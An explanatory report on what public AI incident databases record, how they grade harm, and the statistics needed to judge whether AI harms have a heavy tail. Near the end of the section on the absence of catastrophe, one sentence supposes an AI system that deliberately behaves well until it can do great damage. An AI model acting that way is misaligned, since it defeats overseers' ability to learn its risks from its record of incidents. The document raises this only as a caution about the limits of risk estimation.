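# Estimating the severity distribution of AI incidents from incident databases

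## What AI incident databases record and how they grade harm

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or contributed to harm. The events range from invented citations in a court filing to fatal crashes, and the largest databases hold thousands of them. The idea comes from older industries such as commercial aviation, which has long kept a shared archive of its accidents and close calls. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, that archive has helped make flying safer, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

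Learning of this kind works only if the damage from any single failure stays within limits. Companies and regulators can then proceed by trial and error, investigating each failure and making the next version safer. A plane crash is terrible for the people aboard, but the aviation industry survives and can use the findings. If one failure can be ruinous, the lesson may come too late for anyone to use. So it matters how large AI harms get, as well as how many there are, and whether a few very large ones account for most of the total. These questions concern the severity distribution (the share of incidents that reach each size of harm), and above all its tail, which contains the largest harms. Whether the databases can answer them depends first on which incidents they include and what they record about the size of the harm.

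### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as a spreadsheet in 2018, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), and is now maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide how to handle it. A "report" is a source document, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing or a social media post. An "incident" is the editors' short account of an event, to which they attach every report about that event. A second newspaper story or a later lawsuit should therefore increase the number of reports but not the number of incidents.

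The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires editors to identify four things before adding a new incident: a specific event, an AI system, a harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the account. Editors exclude an event if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near harm counts when something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee stopping a transfer to a fraudster who used a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not count. Editors classify a danger that has not led to a specific event, such as a theoretical attack in a research paper, as an "issue" rather than an incident.

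The bar for harm is deliberately low. An unjustified account suspension or a court filing that a lawyer later had to correct can qualify, but a temporary outage normally cannot. This helps the study of severity because the rules do not exclude the small end of the distribution, though small cases may still go unsubmitted. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, and that most of these contributors send in what they come across in their reading.

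The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a second database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and leaves the sorting to software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps in use since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into clusters. The OECD retrieves the clusters with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
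2. A small language model discards clusters that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label wins. A cluster that started as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles read as hazards.
4. Another model writes the title, summary, harm type and severity from three of the articles.
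5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

Articles can be added to an entry for only four days, so a story that resurfaces later, for example when a trial opens, may well become a new entry.

The distinction between incidents and hazards comes from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The paper defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so, and near misses count as hazards. The fraud that the bank employee stopped would therefore be an incident in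 the AIID and a hazard in the AIM.

A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), has staff who select the entries directly, as the AIID does, but its scope is wider. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of harms from speech generators, lists four classes of AIAAIC entry (system, incident, issue and data), so an entry need not describe an event.

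All these collections are growing quickly. The AIID held just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, and 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in spring 2026. *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page about a project that rates AIID incidents, now lists 1,600. The AIM is far larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the same spring count. By mid-November 2026, the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed a combined total of about 19,011. That total is not a count of harms. More than a third of the spring entries were hazards, and the November entries include the unveiling of a cruise missile and a grant for surveillance satellites, neither of which had yet hurt anyone.

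Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) probably have the best count of distinct events. For *Whose Risks Count?*, they merged the three databases as they stood in early September 2026, used language models to screen out hazards and group duplicate records, and counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC supplied 2,872 of these, and the AIM added the other 6,129.

### The severity scales

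Perset and Aranda grade actual harm at three levels, incident, serious incident and disaster, and attach no numbers to them. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a comparably serious violation of rights or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what is serious, and they allow that many small incidents can add up to a serious one. Their definition of a disaster most closely matches the concern about trial and error because it compares harm with the ability to recover, but it is also the hardest to apply from a news report.

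Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) created a five-level harm scale for the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is reproduced on the database's *CSETv0* page. "Negligible" harm means a minor inconvenience or expense. "Minor" harm means limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties. "Moderate" harm means injuries without deaths, or a material effect on financial, social or political interests. "Severe" harm means grave injury to or death of a small number of people, or significant disruption on at least a regional or national scale. "Critical" harm means many deaths, or serious disruption on a national or global scale.

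Every level above negligible also covers harm that nearly happened, so a "severe" rating may mean a death or a narrow escape. This makes the ratings awkward as a measure of damage. Of the 100 incidents that CSET's annotators coded for whether harm occurred, they marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. CSET's separate AI Harm Framework distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and tangible harm from intangible harm, which is harder to detect and gives noisier data.

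The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates every incident in the AIID on a scale derived from CSET's. A language-model pipeline built and run by Arcola AI reads the reports on each incident and rates its severity separately for each type of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page lists 13 types, ten of them from CSET's taxonomy, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy. The tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. The lowest of the five severity levels, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question. Because the scale rates single incidents, it leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement.

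Numerical criteria are available for a closely related version of the scale, with the original ten types. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published them with the results of an expert survey, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of that survey's 272 experts, prints the scale as well. Three of the ten columns give an idea of it:

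| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
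| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The steps are very uneven. For physical harm, "substantial" spans a factor of about a hundred and "severe" a factor of about ten thousand, so events with 150 deaths and 900,000 deaths get the same label. Financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level. The same words also mean different things on different scales. An automated car killing one pedestrian is a serious incident for the OECD, "severe" for CSET (the fourth of five levels) and "substantial" on the MIT scale (the third level).

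Ratings like these are ordinal. They rank incidents by severity but do not measure the distance between levels, so adding or averaging them has no clear meaning. The levels are also not equivalent across types of harm. Mylius, who built the first version of the tracker, explicitly declines in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) to treat a "severe" privacy breach as equal to a "severe" injury. His spot checks suggested that the model's rating differed from a human reader's by one or two levels in roughly 20% of incidents, more often for types of harm graded qualitatively than for those graded by numbers. The tracker's makers now say that it agrees with an expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other.

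*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses an export of 10 June 2026 with 1,498 incidents. Each incident has a direct, an indirect and an inferred severity rating for each of ten types of harm, or 30 ratings in total. The number of incidents counted as "severe" therefore depends on how the analyst combines these ratings.

### Four measures of size

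Besides a rating, an incident has a number of deaths, a number of people affected and a cost in money. The databases hold some of this. CSET's annotators marked whether anyone had died and had a separate field for the financial cost. One view of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* picks out incidents in which the number of people harmed or exposed to risk exceeds 1,000 or 1 million. (Harmed and exposed are themselves very different things. A faulty product may reach a million users and injure ten.)

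The four measures can give very different ratings for the same event. An AIM entry of 12 November 2026 describes a scheme in which North Korean state hackers used deepfake video calls to steal over $400 million in cryptocurrency. Under the criteria in the table, the theft would rate as severe for financial loss but negligible for physical harm, since the entry mentions no deaths or injuries. The entry refers to victims around the world and hundreds of stolen webcam videos, but includes no count of the people affected. The theft would rank near the top of a list ordered by money and below every fatal crash in the databases on a list ordered by deaths. Combining the measures into a single list requires deciding how many dollars of loss count as much as a death, a moral judgement that can't be derived from the records.

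The entry also records the whole $400 million as AI harm. The deepfakes had to play a real part for the theft to count as an AI incident, but the thieves relied on ordinary social engineering too, and the entry doesn't give enough information to divide the loss between the two.

### Exposure, number and size

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, such as the miles automated cars drive or the conversations people have with chatbots. Without data on exposure, a rise in incidents is hard to interpret, because it can reflect changes in how readily people report harm, how much they use AI and how often a given amount of use goes wrong. McGregor gives the example of automated cars, which are spreading to more roads while becoming safer per mile.

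As an example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate in the same paper that people in the United States had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million but fell from around 60% of the total to around a third. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, but the number and share of harmful conversations can clearly move in opposite directions.

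The AIID has two entries for the same harm in 2024 and twelve in 2025. Several describe what happened to one person, while others summarise a pattern across a whole platform. The researchers had a language model estimate the number of harmful conversations behind each entry. The estimates for the twelve 2025 entries totalled between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all from two entries. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of harm, and the rise from two to twelve is weak evidence of how much the harm grew.

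It helps to write the total harm in a period as a product:

total harm = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × average harm per incident

The first two factors determine the number of incidents, and the severity distribution determines the third. The number and severity of incidents can change independently. Fraudsters could run ten times as many small scams without changing how much harm the worst scam could do, or incidents could become rarer while a single one became able to threaten a whole power grid. The third factor is also the hardest to learn from past incidents if the severity distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a few events can account for much of the total harm.

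The largest harm on record tends to increase as a collection of incidents grows, even if the typical incident and the odds that any given incident is very large stay the same. Suppose the share of incidents that kill a hundred people or more stays at one in a thousand. A collection of 750 incidents would then contain, on average, fewer than one such event, and a collection of 9,000 would contain nine.

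## What it takes to show that a tail is heavy

The largest harm on record grows at a rate that depends on the shape of the tail. Statisticians describe that shape with the survival function, P(X > x), the share of incidents whose harm X exceeds a given size x. If P(X > 100) = 0.01, one incident in a hundred causes more than 100 units of harm, whether the units are deaths, dollars or people affected.

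Three families of curve are the usual candidates. In an exponential distribution, P(X > x) = e^(−x/m), where m is the average harm, and every additional m units of harm divide P(X > x) by about 2.7. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. In a Pareto distribution, also called a power law, P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, where θ is the smallest harm the curve covers and α is the tail exponent. Each tenfold increase in harm divides P(X > x) by 10^α, however large the harm already is.

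All three curves in the table below put one incident in ten above 10 units, and the lognormal and Pareto curves also agree at 100 units.

| Harm greater than | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | practically never | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | practically never | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
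| 1 million | practically never | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Lognormal and Pareto tails are both heavy, because both fall more slowly than an exponential tail. But they are hard to tell apart in the range where most of the data would lie. At 1,000 units they differ by a factor of less than three, and at a million by a factor of about 26,000. A modest amount of data is often enough to rule out an exponential tail, but showing that a tail follows a power law and estimating its exponent takes far more.

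A heavy tail in AI harms would also mean that a year with an exceptionally high total probably had one exceptionally harmful incident. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) illustrates this by comparing height with wealth. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall, but if two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them most likely has nearly all of it.

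### Why averages of past losses mislead

The mean of a Pareto distribution is αθ/(α − 1) when α > 1. With θ = 1, the mean is 2 when α = 2, 3 when α = 1.5, and 11 when α = 1.1. When α ≤ 1, the mean is infinite. The variance depends on the squares of the losses, so it is infinite when α ≤ 2. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the general rule that the average of the nth power of the losses is infinite when α ≤ n.

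Any actual list of losses has a finite average, but if the underlying distribution has an infinite mean, that average never settles down. One of Chen and Wang's examples divides 1 by a random number between 0 and 1, which gives a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Nine results in ten are below 10, but occasionally the random number is tiny and the result is enormous. As the list grows, these enormous results keep pushing the average up.

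When the tail exponent is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but samples estimate it badly. The variance is infinite, so the usual margin of error around an average doesn't apply. A typical sample contains too few of the rare large values, so its average is usually too low. Taleb's example is the 80/20 pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land. In a Pareto distribution that matches this pattern, with an exponent of about 1.13, about 92% of observations fall below the true mean. It takes about 10^11 observations to estimate that mean as precisely as 30 observations would under a bell curve.

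Real harms have a ceiling, since no incident can kill more people than exist. The ceiling makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on where the ceiling is. For a Pareto tail with α = 0.7 and a smallest harm of 1, the mean is about 16 if the tail is cut off at a thousand, 145 at a million, and about 1,170 at a billion. If an analyst has never seen a harm near the ceiling, the estimated mean depends more on the choice of ceiling than on the data.

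The largest past loss is no safer as a guide to future losses. Suppose a database has 1,500 comparable incidents and a new one breaks the record. The chance that the new loss is more than twice the old record is roughly one in 1,500 if the tail is exponential, but one in two if it is Pareto with α = 1. Taleb points out that planners who build a levee to withstand the worst flood on record overlook that this flood itself exceeded the worst one before it.

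Taleb recommends estimating the exponent α first and calculating the mean from it, because the exponent also accounts for large events that have not happened yet. This usually works better than averaging the losses directly, but when α is close to 1, a small error in α causes a very large error in the mean.

### From a list of losses to an exponent

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) describes the most widely used procedure. It defines α by the probability density, so its α is larger by one than the exponent used here. The steps below follow this procedure and add a tail model from the insurance literature.

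1. Choose a threshold u and set aside every loss below it. Few real quantities follow a power law all the way down, so a low threshold lets in events that distort the estimate. A high one throws away useful data. Clauset and colleagues try each possible threshold and keep the one at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data.
2. Fit a tail to the losses above u. A theorem of extreme value theory justifies using the generalized Pareto distribution for the excesses (the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold) when u is high enough. It gives the share of excesses larger than y as (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a power law with α = 1/ξ, a ξ of zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that losses have an upper limit.
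3. If the tail looks like a power law, estimate its exponent with the Hill estimator, α̂ = n / [ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)], where x₁ to xₙ are the n losses above the threshold. Three losses at 2, 4 and 8 times the threshold give 3/(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08), or about 0.72. The standard error is roughly α̂/√n.
4. Check whether a power law is plausible at all. A computer generates some 2,500 artificial data sets from the fitted curve, fits each one afresh and measures how far it strays from its own fit. If fewer than one in ten stray as far as the real data do, Clauset and colleagues reject the power law.
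5. Compare the power law with a lognormal and other alternatives by calculating how probable the data are under each. If the difference is small enough to be chance, the data favour neither.

Analysts often skip the last two steps. They plot the survival function on log-log axes, see a roughly straight line and call it a power law. But when Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three plots looked roughly straight.

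Analysts can also choose the threshold with a Hill plot, which shows the estimate of α for each possible number of top losses. They look for a stretch where the estimate stays level. Chen and Wang give the top 1% to 5% of the sample as a rough guide, but sometimes the plot has no level stretch. Another standard plot shows the average excess above each threshold, which should follow a straight line if the generalized Pareto fits. Klar (2023) notes in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* that this check requires a finite mean, so it fails for the heaviest tails, which are the most dangerous cases. Klar proposes a replacement that works for any distribution.

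### How many large events are enough

For a collection of 1,500 incidents, the guide of 1% to 5% gives 15 to 75 losses above the threshold. If there are 25 and the Hill estimate is 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/√25 = 0.3, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.1. (An exact calculation gives 0.97 to 2.14.) The data are therefore consistent with an infinite mean, as at the bottom of this interval, and with a finite mean and variance, as at the top, where ordinary statistics would work tolerably well.

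The gap is even wider for rare events. A loss above the threshold has about a 1 in 540 chance of being more than a thousand times the threshold at the lower end of the interval, and about a 1 in 1.8 million chance at the upper end.

More data would help, but how much is needed depends on the exponent. With an estimate of 1.5, about 35 events are enough for the interval to exclude both 1 and 2, while with an estimate of 1.2 it takes about 140 to exclude 1. Some insurers have the same trouble even with good claims records. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, discuss marine liability claims for which the estimated exponent varies between about 0.9 and 1.25 depending on the threshold, so it is unclear whether the mean exists.

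These intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they are valid only if the tail follows a power law and the analyst has found the right threshold. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, about 50 observations were enough to estimate α when the threshold was known. In a deliberately difficult test, they needed about 1,000 observations above the threshold to locate it reliably. With 100 observations or fewer, their check could not distinguish a power law from a lognormal or even an exponential distribution.

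They then applied the method to 24 real data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, from city populations to the sizes of wars. A power law was plausible for 17 of them. The test ruled out an exponential distribution for all but three of the 24, but ruled out a lognormal for only one, the sizes of files sent over the web, which a power law also fitted badly. A lognormal fitted the data on terrorist attacks about as well as a power law did, even with 547 events above the threshold, many more than any AI incident database is likely to yield soon.

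A planner who wants to know how often losses will exceed a level that past losses have already reached several times can use either curve. But Clauset and colleagues warn that curves that agree over the observed range can give enormously different answers when extrapolated to rarer and larger events, and AI catastrophes lie far outside that range. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) also acknowledges that nobody can be certain that a real data set came from a distribution with an infinite mean, even when such a model fits best.

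### Why severity ratings cannot supply the exponent

All of this requires numerical losses, but the databases mostly contain ratings. Suppose that 90% of incidents are minor, 9% are moderate and 1% are severe. If those levels begin at 1, 10 and 100 units of harm, the shares fit a Pareto tail with α = 1, which has an infinite mean. If they begin at 1, 3.2 and 10, the same shares fit α = 2, with a finite mean of 2. If they begin at 1, 100 and 10,000, they fit α = 0.5. The ratings can't show which starting points are right, because they record only the order of the levels, which is the same in each case. A larger database would give more precise estimates of the three percentages without making α any less uncertain.

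Some researchers get around this by giving each label a numerical weight. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does so for automated-vehicle incidents between 2014 and 2025, and gives a "substantial" incident a weight of 10. Only three incidents received that rating and 96% were negligible or minor, so the weighted series has little power to discriminate, as the paper acknowledges. The three incidents contribute 30 points to the total. With a weight of 1,000 they would contribute 3,000, and the total would depend mostly on them. How much the worst cases dominate therefore depends on the chosen weights and can't count as a finding about the tail. Giudici and colleagues instead look for measures that rely on the order of the ratings, but these can't provide α either.

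Ratings are more useful when each level has numerical bounds. Virkar and Clauset (2012), in *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, adapted the procedure to data that consist only of counts within ranges. Under a Pareto tail above u, the share of losses between a and b is (u/a)^α − (u/b)^α. The analyst chooses the α that makes the observed counts most probable, then runs the same plausibility check and comparisons as before. The ranges can have any width, but a fit needs at least two.

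Recording losses in wide ranges discards much of the information about their sizes. On the MIT FutureTech scale, the "substantial" level of financial loss starts at $1 million and the "severe" level at $100 million. If α is 1, one in a hundred losses above $1 million exceeds $100 million, and if α is 1.5, one in a thousand does. In either case, a database with 25 losses above $1 million would probably have all of them in the "substantial" level, and even with α = 0.7 this would happen more than a third of the time. So the same 25 events that gave a wide interval when their exact sizes were known may give almost no information about α once they are sorted into levels.

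The problem is worse for physical harm, where the "severe" level is far wider. Even with simulated data, Virkar and Clauset needed roughly 300 observations to reject a power law when the true distribution was lognormal, and more when the ranges were coarser. Raters could avoid most of this loss by keeping the estimated number of deaths or dollars along with the label.

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

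A simpler argument, which doesn't use the exponent, is that catastrophes must be rare or impossible because AI systems have failed many times without causing one. Surgeons have reasoned the same way about new operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations of a calculation known as the rule of three.

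If an event has probability p in each trial, the probability that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So if an event has not occurred in n trials, 3/n is an upper bound on its probability with 95% confidence.

Applying the rule to AI requires a definition of catastrophe, such as the top level of the MIT scale, which begins at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Suppose that none of 1,500 entries reaches that level. The upper bound is then 3/1,500, or 0.2% per entry. If the database gains about 590 entries a year, this bound still permits about 1.2 catastrophes a year. At that pace, 1,500 entries cover only two and a half years, which is too short to rule out something that might happen once a year.

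This bound should not be read as a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that the rule ignores everything else people know. Their main example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old rate, which few radiologists would take seriously. They instead start from a prior (a probability distribution that expresses what is known beforehand) centred on the old rate. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk is 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the true figure is below 0.11%.

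They also show that the choice of prior matters more than usual when there are no events to count, even among priors meant to express ignorance. This is a problem for AI, which has no older agent with a known rate of catastrophe on which to base a prior. Suppose one person starts with an estimate of one in 1,000 per entry, weighted as if it came from 1,000 entries, and another starts with one in a million, weighted as if it came from a million. After 1,500 entries without a catastrophe, the first person's estimate falls to one in 2,500, and the second person's hardly changes. Such a record can lower the estimate of someone who expected frequent catastrophes, but it can't settle a disagreement about how rare they are.

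The rule also assumes that the record is a fair sample of what happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they observed for how long. Thoroughness matters little for an accident that killed a million people, because everyone would know about it, but it matters for slow or hidden damage. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary, where a count of zero means much more if 99% of residents have answered the survey than if 10% have. Database entries are a selected sample of AI failures, so 1,500 of them can't be treated as 1,500 independent draws from all such failures.

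*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that such bounds also become more pessimistic when added together. The sum of 95% bounds for ten kinds of catastrophe is far more pessimistic than any single bound.

Some people see a long run of small failures as a sign that damage is bounded. They have more evidence than the absence of a large failure, because many loss distributions do stop following a power law at the top. Albrecher and Beirlant note that building values and contract limits cap insured losses, and that insurers inspect the largest claims more closely, which can make the tail fall faster than the medium-sized claims would suggest. AI failures may have similar limits, since more people notice a worse incident and there are stronger reasons to switch the system off. On this view, each small failure could have led to something worse, and the fact that none did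 is evidence that the limits work.

Taleb defends the opposing view for heavy-tailed risks in general, arguing that a heavy tail normally produces a run of small failures. Suppose that each of the 1,500 incidents kills at least one person and that the number of deaths has a Pareto tail with α = 1. The chance that no incident kills more than a million people is then 99.85%. With α = 2, a much thinner tail, it is practically 100%. Observing no catastrophe of that size therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the thinner tail, even though the heavier one makes such a catastrophe a million times as likely in each incident.

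This second argument seems the stronger one on the count of zero. It does not show that the tail is heavy, and it leaves room for better evidence of a limit. If damage has a ceiling, large events should bunch up below it. Albrecher and Beirlant describe a statistical test for such bunching and give the example of annual flood losses in Germany from 1980 to 2013. The losses follow a power law at first, but the 15 or so largest are smaller than it predicts, which suggests a limit of about 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. That conclusion required a good number of large floods. Someone who argues that AI harms have a ceiling would likewise need to show large incidents bunching up below it, not just many small ones.

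Both sides also have to assume that future incidents will come from the same distribution as past ones. If only the newest systems have enough reach to cause a catastrophe, and they account for 200 of the 1,500 entries, then the other 1,300 are irrelevant and the upper bound rises from 0.2% to 1.5% per entry. The worst outcomes might also have little to do with everyday failures, as when a system deliberately behaves well until it can do great damage. Small incidents would then come from a different distribution, and even a perfect estimate of α would miss the risk. The tail could just as well become thinner, if safeguards improve faster than the systems' reach grows.

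## What the severity ratings show

The MIT tracker export that Giudici and colleagues analysed is the fullest published set of severity ratings for AI incidents. It has three ratings for each of 1,498 incidents on each of ten types of harm. The direct rating covers harm that followed directly from the incident, the indirect rating covers secondary harm, and the inferred rating covers further harm that the language model inferred from the description. The 44,940 ratings run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), apart from a few zeros, which Giudici and colleagues treat as no recorded harm.

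For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. Nearly all of the other 322 are at levels 2 to 4. Many of the incidents rated 1 may have had no reported loss, rather than a small one. For environmental damage, the same is true of practically the whole database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only one incident has a direct rating above 1.

The ten incidents rated level 5, the highest level, look like strong evidence of a heavy tail. On MIT FutureTech's version of the scale, level 2 for financial loss begins at $10,000 and level 5 at $100 billion. At most 332 incidents reach level 2 and ten reach level 5, so a ten-million-fold increase in the loss reduces the number of incidents by a factor of at most 33. A Pareto curve through those two points has a tail exponent of about 0.22, and the mean of a Pareto distribution is infinite when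 the exponent is 1 or less.

An exponent of 0.22 is hard to believe, because ten direct losses of $100 billion or more would total at least $1 trillion. The tracker may use a lower threshold than MIT FutureTech does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* first tried $10 billion, then raised it because existing estimates already put current damage higher. But that survey asked about the harm from a whole category of risk over five years. A $10 billion loss from a single incident would still be enormous, and the exponent would rise only to 0.25. Some of the ten ratings are probably wrong, or depend on a broad definition of direct loss that includes, say, a temporary fall in a company's market value. Using them as evidence about the tail would require checking all ten by hand.

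### A score built from cumulative shares

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to compare types of harm without putting numbers on how large the harms are. Their AIH score is the area under a curve. The horizontal axis shows the share of incidents at or below each severity level, and the vertical axis shows that level's position on the severity scale, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

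The tracker rates incidents from 0 to 5, which gives six levels. If every incident were rated 1, the curve would rise from one sixth to two sixths across the whole width of the plot, and the area would be 0.25. If every incident were rated 5, the area would be about 0.92. The table below gives Giudici and colleagues' direct AIH scores, the average rating each implies, and a second measure, the distance-Gini index.

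| Type of harm | Direct AIH | Implied average rating | Distance-Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 | 0.3592 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 1.40 | 0.3701 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 | 1.37 | 0.3784 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 | 0.3909 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 1.33 | 0.3870 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 1.14 | 0.4196 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 | 0.4377 |
| Property | 0.2595 | 1.06 | 0.4500 |
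| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 1.01 | 0.4592 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 | 0.4612 |

The third column is possible because the area under the curve simplifies to

AIH = (average rating + 0.5) / 6.

Vei and colleagues show that AIH is a rescaled version of the Criticality Index, an average rank that researchers use for cyber risks. Because the calculation uses ranks, renaming level 5 as level 50 would not change the score. But averaging ranks makes every step count equally, so a move from negligible to minor adds as much to the score as a move from severe to catastrophic. AIH therefore depends on more than the order of the levels, although Vei and colleagues present it as requiring only that.

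The score therefore can't show whether a tail is heavy. Physical harm has a direct AIH of 0.2730, which would result from either about 207 incidents at level 2 or about 52 at level 5, with all the others at level 1. On the MIT FutureTech scale, level 2 would mean injuries and no deaths, while each level 5 incident would have killed more than a million people or threatened humanity's existence. One 2018 entry, which lists airline passengers and crew as the harmed parties, has a direct physical rating of 4, the level for mass casualties. It raises the AIH score as much as three incidents at level 2.

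AIH also depends on how common a type of harm is in the database, because each score averages over all 1,498 incidents, including those without that type of harm. Malicious content ranks first partly because of what people submit. The tracker's "malicious actors" domain contains 567 of the incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the AI systems involved. Physical harm has a low score mainly because most incidents put nobody in physical danger.

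The ranking of harm types also differs between the direct and inferred ratings. Financial harm ranks fourth on the direct ratings but first on the inferred ones, with an AIH of 0.3678. For all ten types, the inferred score is at least as high as the direct score. An analyst who includes inferred harm will therefore find the same incidents more severe, but will rely more on the language model's guesses.

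The score produced quite different priorities in *AI Harmonics*. Vei and colleagues applied it to 816 expert annotations of AIAAIC entries, but they ranked the groups harmed, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top, rather than the damage. Political and economic harm came first with 0.85, and physical harm was joint second with 0.73. The order of the harms hardly changed when they swapped a few neighbouring groups, but when they allowed any ordering of the groups, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The results therefore depend heavily on the ordering of the groups, which they describe as illustrative.

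### Why environmental harm ranks first

Giudici and colleagues' main contribution is a measure that combines the three pathways. It builds on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to study inequality by plotting the share of all income that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive. The Gini index expresses the gap between this curve and perfect equality as a single number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the idea to several quantities at once. It is a solid shape built from a table. For every possible group of rows, it contains a point whose coordinates are the group's share of the rows and its share of each column's total. The shape is larger when the columns are divided more unevenly among the rows.

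Applied to incidents and the size of their harm, this could show whether a few incidents account for most of the damage. But the rows in this study are the five severity levels, the columns are the three pathways, and each cell contains a number of incidents. The distance-Gini index compares every pair of rows:

R = 1/(2dn²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ √[ Σₛ (aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)² / āₛ² ]

Here aᵢₛ is the number of incidents at level i on pathway s, āₛ is the average number per level on that pathway, n is 5 and d is 3. R would be zero if each level had the same number of incidents, and about 0.462 if all incidents were at one level.

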